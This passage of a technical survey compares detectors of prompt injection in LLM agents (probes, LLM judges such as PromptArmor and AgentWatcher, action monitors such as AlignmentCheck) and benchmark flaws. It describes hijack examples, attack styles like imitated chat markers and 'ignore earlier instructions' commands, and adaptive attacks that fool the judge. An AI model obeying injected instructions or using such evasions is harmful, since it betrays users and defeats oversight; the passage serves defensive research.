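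Dong and colleagues did better on unfamiliar data. Their Qwen3-8B probe, trained only on AgentDojo, had an AUROC of 0.965 on a mixture of InjecAgent and another agent benchmark. Fomin's task is broader, since it also includes jailbreaks and harmful requests, and the datasets may use different definitions of "malicious". Dong and colleagues also did not compare attacks with clean twins, so position and length may have helped their probe.

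Whether a probe beats a text classifier on unfamiliar datasets depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept. Fomin compared the Llama-3.1-8B probe with two Meta detectors, each time setting the probe's threshold to match the detector's false-positive rate on harmless datasets. At a rate of 3%, the probe caught 60.4% of indirect injections and Llama Guard 3 caught 27.4%. At 0.4%, the probe caught 20.5% and Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%. The lower rate is closer to what an agent needs if it reads many tool results per task. However, Prompt Guard 2 may have had an advantage, because Meta could have trained it on some of these public datasets, while the probe was never trained on the dataset being tested.

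## Language models as judges of tool results

When a probe flags a tool result, the operator can ask another language model, as a second check, whether the result contains an injection. This judge needs no training on attacks and can take the user's request into account. Early judges were unreliable. Google's prompted classifier flagged up to 82% of harmless spam, and the two small judges that Liu tested flagged 6.7% and 11.8% of harmless AgentDojo results at their default threshold. Later judges use larger models or more detailed instructions, and some remove only the suspicious passage.

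Seeing the user's request helps the judge because whether an instruction is wanted depends on the task. For example, one AgentDojo bill includes an instruction to pay for a car rental by bank transfer, which the agent should follow only if the user wants the bill paid.

### PromptArmor: removing the passage

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts an ordinary language model between the tools and the agent. It prompts the model to say whether a tool result contains an injection and, if so, to copy out the injected text. Code then deletes that text and passes the rest to the agent. The model's copy often differs from the original in spacing or punctuation, so the code searches for the same words in the same order and allows any characters between them. This loose matching could occasionally delete harmless text as well.

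They tested four models in this role on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and four standard attack templates. The attack success rate counts an attacker's goal as achieved if any of the four templates worked:

| Defense | False-positive rate | Injections missed | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 54.5% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 51.4% | 6.8% |
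| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 68.7% | 0.5% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 76.4% | 0.1% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 28.4% | 22.0% | 29.7% | 18.9% |

With the three newer models, the agent completed more tasks under attack than without a defense, because it could continue with the cleaned result. Even these low false-positive rates add up over a long task. If errors are independent, a task with 100 harmless results has a 43% chance of at least one false alarm at GPT-4.1's rate and a 7% chance at GPT-4o's. If 0.07% of inputs contained injections, as with hidden instructions in résumés, about half of GPT-4o's alarms would be correct. At the injection rate measured for web pages, about 1% would be.

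Small changes to the prompt can greatly affect a weak model. GPT-3.5 had not learned the term "prompt injection", so Shi and colleagues added a definition. The definition cut the share of injections the model missed from 60% to 16%, but raised its false-positive rate from 0.06% to 11.2%. The agent also completed fewer tasks under attack with the definition (51%) than without it (70%), even though fewer attacks succeeded.

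Model size also mattered. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, flagged 63% of harmless results without reasoning and missed 76% of injections with it. Qwen3-8B missed 27% of injections without reasoning and 16% with it. Qwen3-32B made almost no errors with or without reasoning.

Shi and colleagues measured task completion only under attack, so their figures do not show how many tasks PromptArmor's false alarms spoil. The AgentWatcher paper, which presents a competing judge, later reported that PromptArmor caused no loss of task completion in attack-free AgentDojo runs. In the same test, however, PromptArmor stopped far fewer attacks than Shi and colleagues had reported, reducing the attack success rate only from 22% to 14%. The two groups used different agents and may have used different models as the judge.

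### AgentWatcher: finding the influential text

A judge may miss a short injection in a long history of emails and web pages. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) therefore waits until the agent proposes an action, then gives the judge only the text that seems to have influenced that action.

To find that text, they run the request, all the outside text and the proposed action through Llama-3.1-8B and record the attention weights that connect the action to the outside text. Let *a*(*i*) be the average weight on token *i* of the outside text, taken over all layers, all sets of weights and all tokens of the action. The method scores every window of ten tokens by its average:

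*S*(*i*) = (*a*(*i*) + *a*(*i* + 1) + … + *a*(*i* + 9)) / 10

The method takes the highest-scoring window and adds the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it. It repeats this until it has three non-overlapping passages or 630 tokens in total. Cutting the text into fixed blocks could split an injection between two of them. The agent can be a closed model because a separate model supplies the attention weights.

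The judge is Qwen3-4B, which receives the three passages, the user's request, the proposed action and a list of written rules. Ten rules describe injections, such as instructions that go beyond the user's task. Others describe what to let through, including instructions the agent needs for the task and content from a source the user named. If the user asks the agent to read Alice's email, instructions in that email do not count as an injection. Applied mechanically, this rule would also let through an attack placed on a web page the user had named, but the judge treats the rules as guidance and weighs them against one another.

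Wang and colleagues also trained the judge on 20,000 examples, half of which contained injections. The judge earned a reward for answering "no" on a harmless example. On an injected one, the reward depended on how closely the text the judge copied out matched the real injection, so answering "yes" and copying the wrong sentence earned nothing.

AgentWatcher reports attack success and task completion instead of detection and false-positive rates. On a sample of AgentDojo cases with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, it reduced the success rate of two attacks from 22% to 1% and 0%. Without an attack, the agent completed 71% of tasks with AgentWatcher and 73% without a defense. Across seven agents, task completion fell by at most four percentage points.

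This test may not be very sensitive to false alarms, though. In the same comparison, an agent with PIGuard also completed 71% of tasks, although Liu found that PIGuard flags at least one harmless result in 60% of AgentDojo's tasks. The two studies may have treated flagged results differently.

The results on AgentDojo seem to come mostly from the rules. They were almost the same when the judge received all the outside text instead of selected passages, and when the special training was skipped. Selecting passages helped more on long code files, where it cut the success rate of one attack from 10% to 3%. The content of the rules also affected how many harmless tasks the agent completed. When a language model wrote ten rules from a sample of the training data, all describing attacks, the agent completed 65% of tasks. With five rules about what is an injection and five about what is not, it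 completed 71%.

### When outside instructions are helpful

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, argue that AgentDojo hides false alarms because its data contains few instructions that an agent needs to follow. A defense can delete every instruction it finds and still do well. They wrote 60 longer tasks, involving shopping, code repositories and daily errands, in which the agent must follow at least one helpful instruction from outside, such as a request to log in before paying. The table shows results for a GPT-4o agent. Wang and colleagues measured AgentWatcher, and the other figures come from Li and colleagues:

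| Defense | Tasks completed without attacks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| AgentWatcher | 48.3% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 0.0% | 0.9% |

PIGuard and ProtectAI's classifier stopped nearly all attacks but left the agent almost useless. AgentWatcher stopped every attack and lost only three of the 32 tasks that the undefended agent completed, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

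In one case, AgentWatcher's judge mistook a harmless email for an injection. The user had asked the agent to buy a set of pencils. The outside text included an email from Alice, who wanted a new light bulb and gave her username and password so that the purchase could go through her account. The judge flagged the email because it requested an unrelated payment with someone else's login. An attacker could have written the same email, and Wang and colleagues note that such cases can be hard to judge without knowing whether the sender is trustworthy.

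The agent was only verifying a one-time code for the pencil order, which had nothing to do with the light bulb. But AgentWatcher always selects three passages, however weak their influence, and instructs its judge to report any injection it finds, even if the agent's action is correct. A rule that ignored injections that didn't affect the action might have avoided this false alarm, but it could also leave a real injection in place for a later step.

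### A high AUROC with no detections

OpenAI offers developers a judge that checks each tool call before it runs and each tool result after it arrives. The judge receives the user's request and gives a confidence between 0 and 1 that the call or result does not fit it. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a test on 1,000 synthetic records of agents' conversations, half of them with a mismatch:

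| Model | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.943 | 0.0% | 1.2 s |
| GPT-4.1-mini (default) | 0.993 | 98.6% | 1.5 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.999 | 99.8% | 1.7 s |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 99.8% | 4.0 s |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.000 | 99.8% | 5.9 s |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.999 | 99.6% | 5.9 s |

GPT-4.1-nano had an AUROC of 0.943 but caught nothing at a 1% false-positive rate. At a detection rate of 80%, its precision was 98.2%, or about 400 correct alarms and seven false ones. With 500 harmless records, that is a false-positive rate of about 1.5%, just over the limit. The model probably gave many records the same top confidence score, including more than five harmless ones, so even the strictest threshold flagged more than 1% of the harmless records.

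An operator who could accept 1.5% false alarms would therefore find the model useful. But catching more injections would raise the false-positive rate, which the precision figures imply is about 17% at 90% detection and about 42% at 95%.

The judge looks for anything that does not fit the request, so these figures are not detection rates for injections. If a user asks about the weather and the tool also returns a bank balance, the judge should flag the result, even though it contains no instruction. An injection that fits the request might pass. Many of the mismatches also seem easy to spot, such as when an agent looks up bank accounts after the user asked it to schedule a meeting.

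### Rewriting every tool result

Bhagwatkar and colleagues go further than PromptArmor with a filter, the Sanitizer, that receives the user's request and the tool result and rewrites the whole result, leaving out anything that looks like an injection. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it reduced the attack success rate from 58% to 0% and raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 50% to 69%.

In runs without attacks, the share of tasks completed fell from 83% to 74%. A more detailed breakdown gives 68% instead of 74%, with the largest drop in the Slack setting, from 92% to 60%. On *τ-bench*, the share rose from 52% to 59%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine AgentDojo tasks that failed more often with the filter, and attributed two of the failures to the filter and seven to the agent's own mistakes. But an agent also makes random mistakes without a filter, so such mistakes alone would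 not explain a consistent drop.

They also report a false-positive rate of 0%, which is hard to reconcile with the two failures they attribute to the filter. In one, it marked the ordinary car-rental bill as unsafe. In the other, a user wanted to update the rent payment to a new landlord, and a tool returned the user's own account number. Because this number differed from the landlord's, the filter classified it as a possible attempt to redirect money and deleted it. This false alarm happened because the filter was shown the user's request, which contained the landlord's number.

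### Why the benchmarks may be too easy

Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the filter's perfect score to weak tests. The standard attacks use fixed formats and conspicuous tags, which a language model easily recognizes. Several benchmarks also measure the wrong thing:

- In some AgentDojo tasks, the injection replaces the data that the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill. The agent then fails even if it ignores the attack.
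- One AgentDojo task counts as completed only if the recipient has exactly one new message, so an agent that sends the right message and one more fails. Correcting such problems raised an undefended agent's completion rate under attack from 61% to 72%.
- Agent Security Bench adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from about 70% to 9%.
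- InjecAgent does not measure whether the agent completes the user's task, so a filter that deleted everything would get a perfect score.

They then built harder attacks for AgentDojo's Slack setting. They tried the standard attacks first and used more deceptive or adaptive ones only if those failed. The total success rate reached 75.5% against PromptArmor and 30% against the Sanitizer, compared with 8% and 0% for the standard attacks alone. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that fixed attacks make many defenses look stronger than they are. Filters were weakest when the user let outside text decide what the agent should do, for example by telling it to complete a to-do list on a web page.

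### Delay and cost

A judge takes seconds per check, while a probe adds almost no time. OpenAI's judge runs twice for each tool call. If the checks run one after another, they add about 10 seconds with the default model and 28 seconds with GPT-5 to an average AgentDojo task, which has 3.5 calls. For a task with 100 calls, they add about 5 minutes with the default model and 13 minutes with GPT-5. AgentWatcher takes 8.2 seconds per check on one A100, a data-center graphics processor, so 100 checks take almost 14 minutes.

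Rewriting is slow because the filter has to regenerate every tool result, even the harmless ones. The Sanitizer increased the median number of tokens written per task from 271 to 723 and the time for a full attack-free run of AgentDojo from 511 to 1,697 seconds.

Wang and colleagues recommend running their judge only before risky actions. A programming agent could read files and run tests unchecked, but the judge would run before the agent used a password or published code. Running the judge less often leaves fewer opportunities for false alarms. Kale and Vishwanath's two-stage design also reduces the number of checks by running a probe first, but injections that the probe misses never reach the judge.

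### The judge reads the attack too

An injection can target the judge as well as the agent, as Google's researchers warned about their own classifier. It could include a message to the judge that convinces it nothing is wrong, so adding a second model that can be fooled may seem to provide little extra protection.

Shi and colleagues reply that detecting an injection is easier than resisting one. Attacks succeeded against their undefended GPT-4.1 agent in 55% of cases, but the same model missed only 0.13% of injections when asked to find them. The judge also has no tools, so an attacker who fools it gains only a wrong verdict and must still hijack the agent. This helps less if the same texts fool both models, which seems more likely when the agent and the judge are the same model.

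The evidence from attacks aimed at judges is mixed. Shi and colleagues used an automated method to revise attacks against an agent protected by PromptArmor, and only 0.3% succeeded. But those attacks were fairly weak, succeeding only 37% of the time without a defense. AgentWatcher kept the success rates of six kinds of adaptive attack between 3% and 9% on a code-completion task. Wang and colleagues credit the markers in their prompt that show the judge where the untrusted text begins and ends, but acknowledge that defending against strong adaptive attacks remains very difficult.

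Bhagwatkar and colleagues' harder attacks are the best evidence for the objection. In one case, the Sanitizer accepted a false claim that the user had already verified a request, and the agent carried out the request. In another, it detected disguised characters in a hotel review, translated the injection they contained into plain English and passed it on. A judge that sees only the agent's actions is less exposed to such text but has less information for recognizing an injection.

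## Scoring what the agent does: detectors on tool-call records

An injection does harm only if the agent acts on it, so a detector can score the record of the agent's tool calls and their results instead of the incoming text. An email that sounds suspicious should cause no alarm if the agent only summarizes it. *ActGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to each action just before it runs.

In the published tests, this approach avoids some false alarms but raises others, and rare attacks are as much of a problem as they are for detectors that score inputs.

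### A loan application and an email thread

In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) published 12,536 labeled synthetic records of agents working in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, wrote both the agents' actions and the tool results.

In one record, a user wants to apply for a $10,000 loan and check the fees. The agent looks up the credit score, the account balance and then the fees. The fee lookup returns the fee along with a supposed policy that applicants' sensitive information must go to an outside address for review. The agent then registers that address as a payment recipient. In another record, a user asks the agent to summarize an email thread and send the summary to two colleagues. One message in the thread includes a request to forward a document to the company's audit address, and the agent's summary mentions a $5,000 payment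 to a vendor. Pinjari and Saint-Germain label this record harmless because every recipient belongs to the user's company and the actions match the request.

The collection has 5,536 hijacked records, 4,000 ordinary harmless ones, 1,500 look-alikes such as the email thread, and 1,500 failed attacks, in which the agent reads an injection and refuses it. Suspicious vocabulary is a poor sign of hijacking in this collection, since at least one of 26 suspicious terms appears in 97% of the look-alikes and 95% of the failed attacks, but in only 71% of the hijacked records. The researchers also had the model that wrote the records review them, and it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 look-alikes, often because they contained "suspicious content".

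### Asking about the text or about the action

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested how much a judge's performance depends on the question it is asked. They gave the language model Gemma 4 the same session with two different questions, one about the intent behind the tasks in the conversation and one about the agent's current action. On sessions built from AgentDojo, the AUROC was 0.521 for the question about intent and 0.985 for the question about the current action.

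The harmless sessions in this test all contain an injection that the agent refuses, so they differ from the hijacked sessions in what the agent does but hardly at all in what it reads. This makes the test especially hard for a judge that assesses the text, which might do better on sessions with no injection. Even so, the judge could tell attempted attacks from successful ones by looking at actions. When asked about actions, it caught 99.7% of hijacked sessions at a threshold that flagged at most 10% of harmless ones. When asked about intent, it flagged at least 63% of harmless sessions at any threshold.

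A 10% false-positive rate is still high, though. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, only about 17% of the alerts would be correct.

### An audit of eleven evaluations

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, published in October 2026, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki audited eleven evaluations of detectors that score agents' records. In test sets that included both normal and anomalous examples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total. No evaluation varied this share to see how results would change if attacks were rarer. Six evaluations reported no test on data from a second benchmark or source. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed some detectors.

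The main dataset in Zavrak's *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) has 3,797 attacked sessions and 605 harmless ones, so a program that flagged every session would have a precision of 86%. Precision can be inflated in the same way when testing detectors of ordinary agent failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 97% to 99% on a set of runs in which 87% had failed, but concludes that most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates.

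### Detection when 2% of sessions are hijacked

Abbasi and colleagues then trained five detectors on AgentDrift. The simplest uses ten numbers that describe the agent's behavior, such as how many calls it made and what share of them send or change something. The second adds how often each tool appears. The third is a small neural network that takes the tools' names in order, along with the ten numbers. The fourth converts each step into an embedding, and the fifth uses all the words in the record, including the tool results. For comparison, they tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt from Meta that has a language model judge each action and needs no training.

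They set each trained detector's threshold to catch 80% of the hijacked records in the training data. The test set had 831 hijacked records, 600 ordinary harmless ones and 225 look-alikes. The last column assumes that 2% of sessions are hijacked:

| Detector | AUROC | Hijacked flagged | Harmless flagged | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Behavior and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
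| Tool sequence | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| All words | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | at least 77% |
| AlignmentCheck, open model | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |

If 20 of 1,000 sessions were hijacked, the detector that combines behavior and tool counts would catch about 15 of them and flag about 188 of the 980 harmless sessions. It has an AUROC of 0.879 but would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If one session in 1,000 were hijacked, its precision would be 0.4%. The detectors based on all words and on embeddings did far better, but their results depended on how the data were made. The embedding detector had an AUROC of 0.998 and flagged 0.1% of harmless records.

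The 2% is an assumption. Agents resist many of the injections they read, so successful hijacks must be rarer than injections. But a session can include dozens of web pages and emails, which makes the rate per session higher than the rate per page. These detectors score a session only after it has finished, so a false alarm takes up an analyst's time but does not block a task. With about 200 alerts per 1,000 sessions, an operator with many users would still need a large team to review them.

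### The mix of harmless sessions

Precision also depends on which harmless sessions the detector encounters. The detector with tool counts flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless records and 38.7% of look-alikes. Look-alikes made up 27% of the harmless test records, which gives the overall rate of 19.2%. With the attack rate held at 2%, Abbasi and colleagues calculated the precision for three mixes:

| Harmless sessions | False-positive rate | Precision |
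|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 27% look-alikes | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Look-alikes only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

The detector, its threshold and the attacks are the same in every row, but the precision varies threefold. A published precision figure is therefore of little use without a description of the harmless cases used to calculate it.

### When half the tools are new

Companies keep adding tools to their agents, so a detector will encounter some that were not in its training data. To measure the effect, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of randomly chosen tools in the test records and left everything else unchanged. The table gives the AUROC at three levels of coverage, meaning the share of test calls whose tool the detector knows:

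| Detector | 100% known | 48% known | None known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Behavior and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.825 | 0.787 |
| Tool sequence | 0.936 | below 0.825 | 0.674 |

When about half the calls used unknown tools, the detector with tool counts lost its advantage over the simpler one, and the sequence detector, which had been the best on familiar tools, became the worst. When none of the tools were known, the sequence detector flagged 74% of harmless records, up from 4.5%.

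The cause is that the training data contained no unknown tools. The sequence detector represents each tool by a list of numbers that it adjusts during training, and it uses one extra list for any unknown tool. Without examples, it never learned useful values for that list. The detector with tool counts has a similar problem. If all the tools in a record are unknown, all its counts are zero, and its learned weights turn those zeros into a constant shift toward "hijacked". When the researchers left one of the five areas of work out of training, this shift multiplied the estimated odds of a hijack by 5 to 7 for every record from that area, harmless or not.

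To remedy this in the sequence detector, the researchers randomly replaced 20% of the tool names with the marker for an unknown tool during training. This raised the AUROC with no known tools from 0.674 to 0.794. The false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage, and performance on familiar tools did not suffer.

Thresholds can fail even without this problem. The embedding detector treats a new tool's name as ordinary text, so it has no untrained input. It still ranked records well in areas of work left out of its training, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three of the five areas. In the other two, it caught only 35% and 62% of the hijacked records.

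The change in ranking may be less common outside AgentDrift, whose five areas share no tools. A similar test on AgentDojo did not consistently reproduce it. Tool names can also mislead a detector when different tasks use different tools, as in Zavrak's data, because the detector can learn which tools go with attacked tasks. One detector that used tool names and basic measurements of each call had an AUROC of 0.898 when training and test sessions shared tasks, but 0.640 when the test tasks were new.

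### From AgentDrift to AgentDojo

Abbasi and colleagues next applied the detectors trained on AgentDrift to recorded AgentDojo runs of five commercial models. The runs consisted of 2,294 successful hijacks and 392 runs without an attack. All five detectors performed at about chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The detector with tool counts flagged 22.5% of the hijacked runs and 22.4% of the runs without an attack.

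When trained on AgentDojo, the same kinds of detector had AUROCs between 0.741 and 0.996 on user tasks they had not seen. So the AgentDojo runs do contain usable signals, but not the ones that detectors trained on AgentDrift had learned.

New tools explain part of the failure, since only 7.5% of the calls in AgentDojo used a tool that also appears in AgentDrift. They cannot explain why the detector that uses all words did no better, with an AUROC of 0.520. That detector seems to have learned how each benchmark was made. In AgentDrift, the token "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary harmless training records but in fewer than 5% of hijacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appears in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no harmless run, so searching for these phrases gives an AUROC of 0.998.

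Pinjari and Saint-Germain had already found another such shortcut in AgentDrift. In four of the five areas, most of the invented users appear in only one category of record. A program could correctly label 86% of test records as hijacked or not by looking up the user's details in the training data and ignoring what the agent did. Always answering "not hijacked" would be right 56% of the time.

This makes high scores on AgentDrift hard to interpret. In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a detector on the collection and reported an F1 score of 0.983 (F1 combines precision and detection rate). It flagged only 2.9% of look-alikes and none of the 218 failed attacks in its test. Abbasi and colleagues' embedding detector follows DriftNet's design and scored almost as high on the same data split, with an F1 of 0.973, but its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.481. DriftNet itself might transfer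 better, but its code and weights were not available for testing.

The two benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks, definitions of a hijack and the models that produced the records, so the experiment cannot show which difference matters most. The result is consistent with Liu's finding that rankings of input detectors carry over poorly from one benchmark to another.

### AlignmentCheck

AlignmentCheck, which Chennabasappa and colleagues developed at Meta, runs after each action an agent takes. A language model receives the user's request and the agent's actions so far, but not the tool results, and judges whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. The model is instructed to flag only actions that are clearly unrelated to the request.

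In one AgentDojo case, a user asks an agent to visit two colleagues' websites and send them feedback. The agent opens the first colleague's site, which AlignmentCheck allows. It then opens a site that the user never mentioned, and AlignmentCheck flags the call, even though its judge did not receive the text that sent the agent there.

In Meta's own test, with Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, AlignmentCheck caught about 83% of hijacks and flagged 2.5% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, about 40% of the flagged sessions would be real hijacks. On recorded AgentDojo runs, AlignmentCheck reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 2.9%. The share of tasks completed fell from 47.7% to 43.1%, so it would have stopped roughly one in ten of the tasks the agents had completed.

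Abbasi and colleagues ran the prompt with two other models, the open Llama 3.3 70B and the commercial Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AgentDojo, the AUROCs were 0.930 and 0.934, far above those of every detector trained on AgentDrift. They then applied AlignmentCheck's own rule, which flags a session if the judge objects to any action in it:

| Judge | Test data | Hijacked flagged | Harmless flagged | Precision at 2% |
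|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

AlignmentCheck is good at ranking sessions on a benchmark it was not trained on, but most of its alerts would still be false. The commercial model had the lowest false-positive rate on AgentDojo and the highest on AgentDrift, possibly because AgentDrift's harmless agents sometimes do odd things. In the email thread described above, the agent's summary tells colleagues to transfer $5,000 to a vendor, which the user had not asked for. A careful judge could reasonably object to that, so some of these "false" alarms may reflect flaws in the data.

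Errors under this rule also add up over a session, as they do when a detector screens every tool result. *AgentTracer* (2026), another method that compares actions with the user's intent, wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5%) in 100 harmless AgentDyn runs. If errors are independent, a run of average length, about 3.7 steps, would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one wrongly flagged step. AgentTracer avoids some of these alarms by reporting an injection only if it can trace the flagged action back to outside content.

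Judging actions does have a clear advantage for attacks that fail. Of Abbasi and colleagues' 4,987 AgentDojo runs in which the attack failed, AlignmentCheck flagged 21% with the open model and 6% with the commercial one, while the detector that used all words and was trained on AgentDojo flagged 31%. An analyst looking for damage would have fewer of these harmless cases to investigate.

### Harmless sessions in tests and in use

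The 32% precision (95% confidence interval 20% to 59%) is the study's most encouraging figure for AlignmentCheck, but it is based on about 15 false alarms among 392 harmless runs. The researchers also excluded runs with fewer than two tool calls, which removed 236 harmless runs. Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it with that benchmark in mind.

AgentDojo's harmless tasks are also unusually easy for a detector that judges actions. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of its 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads. In the other 91, an action that does not follow from the request is probably an attack. In real work, an agent may need to install a missing program before running another. Without the tool results, AlignmentCheck cannot determine why such a step was necessary, so it could raise more false alarms than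 it did on AgentDojo.

Abbasi and colleagues scored only finished sessions, by which time a file or payment may already have been stolen. Pramod and colleagues also measured timing, and in 95% of hijacked sessions their judge of actions first raised an alarm after the agent had committed to the attacker's task and no later than the tool call that carried it out. An operator could use such a judge to stop many attacks, but each false alarm would then interrupt a user's task instead of adding a session to an analyst's list.

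## Detectors in products: what a false alarm costs

The same wrong score can cost a user a second of waiting or an entire task, depending on what the product does with flagged text. The harshest response is to stop the task. Products also use five others:

| Response to a flag | Cost of a false alarm | What happens after a correct flag |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the whole result | The agent loses data it may need | The agent also loses the harmless data around the injection |
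| Cut out a passage | The agent loses that passage | The agent keeps the rest |
| Warn the model | The agent may distrust useful text | The agent keeps everything, including the injection |
| Run a second check | Delay and computing cost | The second check may wrongly clear the attack |
| Ask the user | An interruption, and less attention to the next question | The user may approve the attack anyway |

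### Dropping the whole result

*RAISED* (2026) describes a typical setup. Prompt Guard 2 scores every new tool result, and the software replaces any flagged result with a note saying that it omitted the data because of a prompt injection. The agent then has to finish the task without that data.

In AgentDojo's 2024 tests, ProtectAI's detector cut the share of user tasks completed under attack by more than half, but the results do not show how much of that loss came from false alarms and how much from correct flags.

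A comparison from November 2026 separates the two causes better. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, ran open models on AgentDojo behind several detectors and discarded every flagged result. The table shows Qwen3-4B, with 420 combinations of user task and attacker task for each attack. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of user tasks completed:

| Attack | No defense | PromptGuard | PIGuard |
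|---|---|---|---|
| Command to ignore earlier instructions | 25% / 46% | 0% / 20% | 5% / 41% |
| InjecAgent's wording | 26% / 46% | 0% / 18% | 6% / 35% |
| Formatted message in the user's name | 27% / 50% | 20% / 38% | 1% / 30% |
| Imitated tool formats | 42% / 48% | 31% / 36% | 4% / 32% |
| Imitated chat markers | 46% / 32% | 0.2% / 16% | 1% / 31% |
| None | – / 62% | – / 64% | – / 64% |

Under the attack that imitates chat markers, the agent protected by PromptGuard finished 68 of the users' 420 tasks (16.19%), compared with 134 for the undefended agent. Only one of the 420 attacks succeeded.

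Most of this loss must come from correct flags rather than false alarms, because without an attack the agent completed 62 of 97 tasks with PromptGuard and 60 without it. The injections sat inside emails and files that the agent needed, so discarding a flagged result also removed information the task required. Results for the other attacks fit this explanation. The agent finished 16% to 20% of tasks under the three attacks that PromptGuard stopped almost completely, and 36% to 38% under the two that it often missed.

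Some of these losses are acceptable, because an agent that fails to pay a bill has at least not sent money to an attacker. An undefended agent may complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run, so He and colleagues warn that a high completion rate under attack does not by itself mean the agent is safe.

Correct flags also do less damage when attacks are rare. If 0.07% of results contained injections, the rate measured for instructions in résumés, a detector that caught them all would discard 700 injected results per million and, at a 1% false-positive rate, almost 10,000 harmless ones. Correct flags cause most of the losses in the table because every attacked task contains an injection, but in ordinary use false alarms would probably cause most of them. One exception is when an attacker wants the agent to lose data. For example, an obvious injection posted in the reviews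 of a rival's hotel could make the agent discard the whole listing.

Results for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, are harder to interpret. When there was no attack, the model completed 39 of 97 tasks without PromptGuard and 31 with it. Liu found that Prompt Guard 2 flags a harmless result in only two of these tasks, so most of the drop may come from chance or from differences in the agent's tool calls.

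In Liu's count, PIGuard flags at least one harmless result in 60% of AgentDojo's tasks, yet in another study, discarding flagged results did not reduce the number of tasks that Qwen3-4B completed when there was no attack. One possible reason is that some flagged results, such as "Password updated.", only confirm a finished action. Discarding these confirmations does not change the simulated accounts, which AgentDojo checks. The two studies may also have passed the text to PIGuard in different forms. On AgentDyn, however, whose tasks depend on helpful instructions in outside text, PIGuard made the agent fail most tasks.

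### Cutting out a passage

PromptArmor deletes only the injection, which avoids most of the loss from correct flags. *MetaPI* (2026) notes that PromptArmor also blocks none of the agent's calls, so the agent can continue the task.

A false alarm then removes only the flagged words, but the task may depend on them, as when the Sanitizer removed the account number from a rent payment. The loss can also be harder to notice. Without a note that data was omitted, the agent may answer confidently from the shortened email instead of looking elsewhere or telling the user.

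The agent can also learn to ignore injections while using the text around them, which makes deletion unnecessary. After He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to do this, it completed 65% of tasks without an attack and 58% under the chat-marker attack, which succeeded in 1.4% of cases. But training can make an agent too cautious, which has much the same effect as a false alarm. In their tests, ordinary supervised training on the same attacks reduced the share of tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed without an attack from 40% to 30%.

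### Warning the model: Anthropic's probes and classifiers

Anthropic has published more detail than most companies about what its products do when a detector flags an input. In Claude Code, its programming agent, a probe scans files, web pages and command output before they reach the model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, flagged content stays in place, but the agent gets a warning to treat it as suspect and return to what the user asked for.

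A false alarm therefore loses no data, though the agent may disregard a legitimate instruction, such as a step in a setup file. Dong and colleagues' experiment suggests that this harm is small if warnings appear only after a flag. But a warning protects less than deletion does, because the model still processes the injection and may follow it.

Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, has classifiers that scan all untrusted content for commands in hidden text, altered images or deceptive buttons. After a flag, the software steers the model's behavior. In a post about Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported how often attacks succeeded against four models. The automated attacker combined many known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment:

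| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
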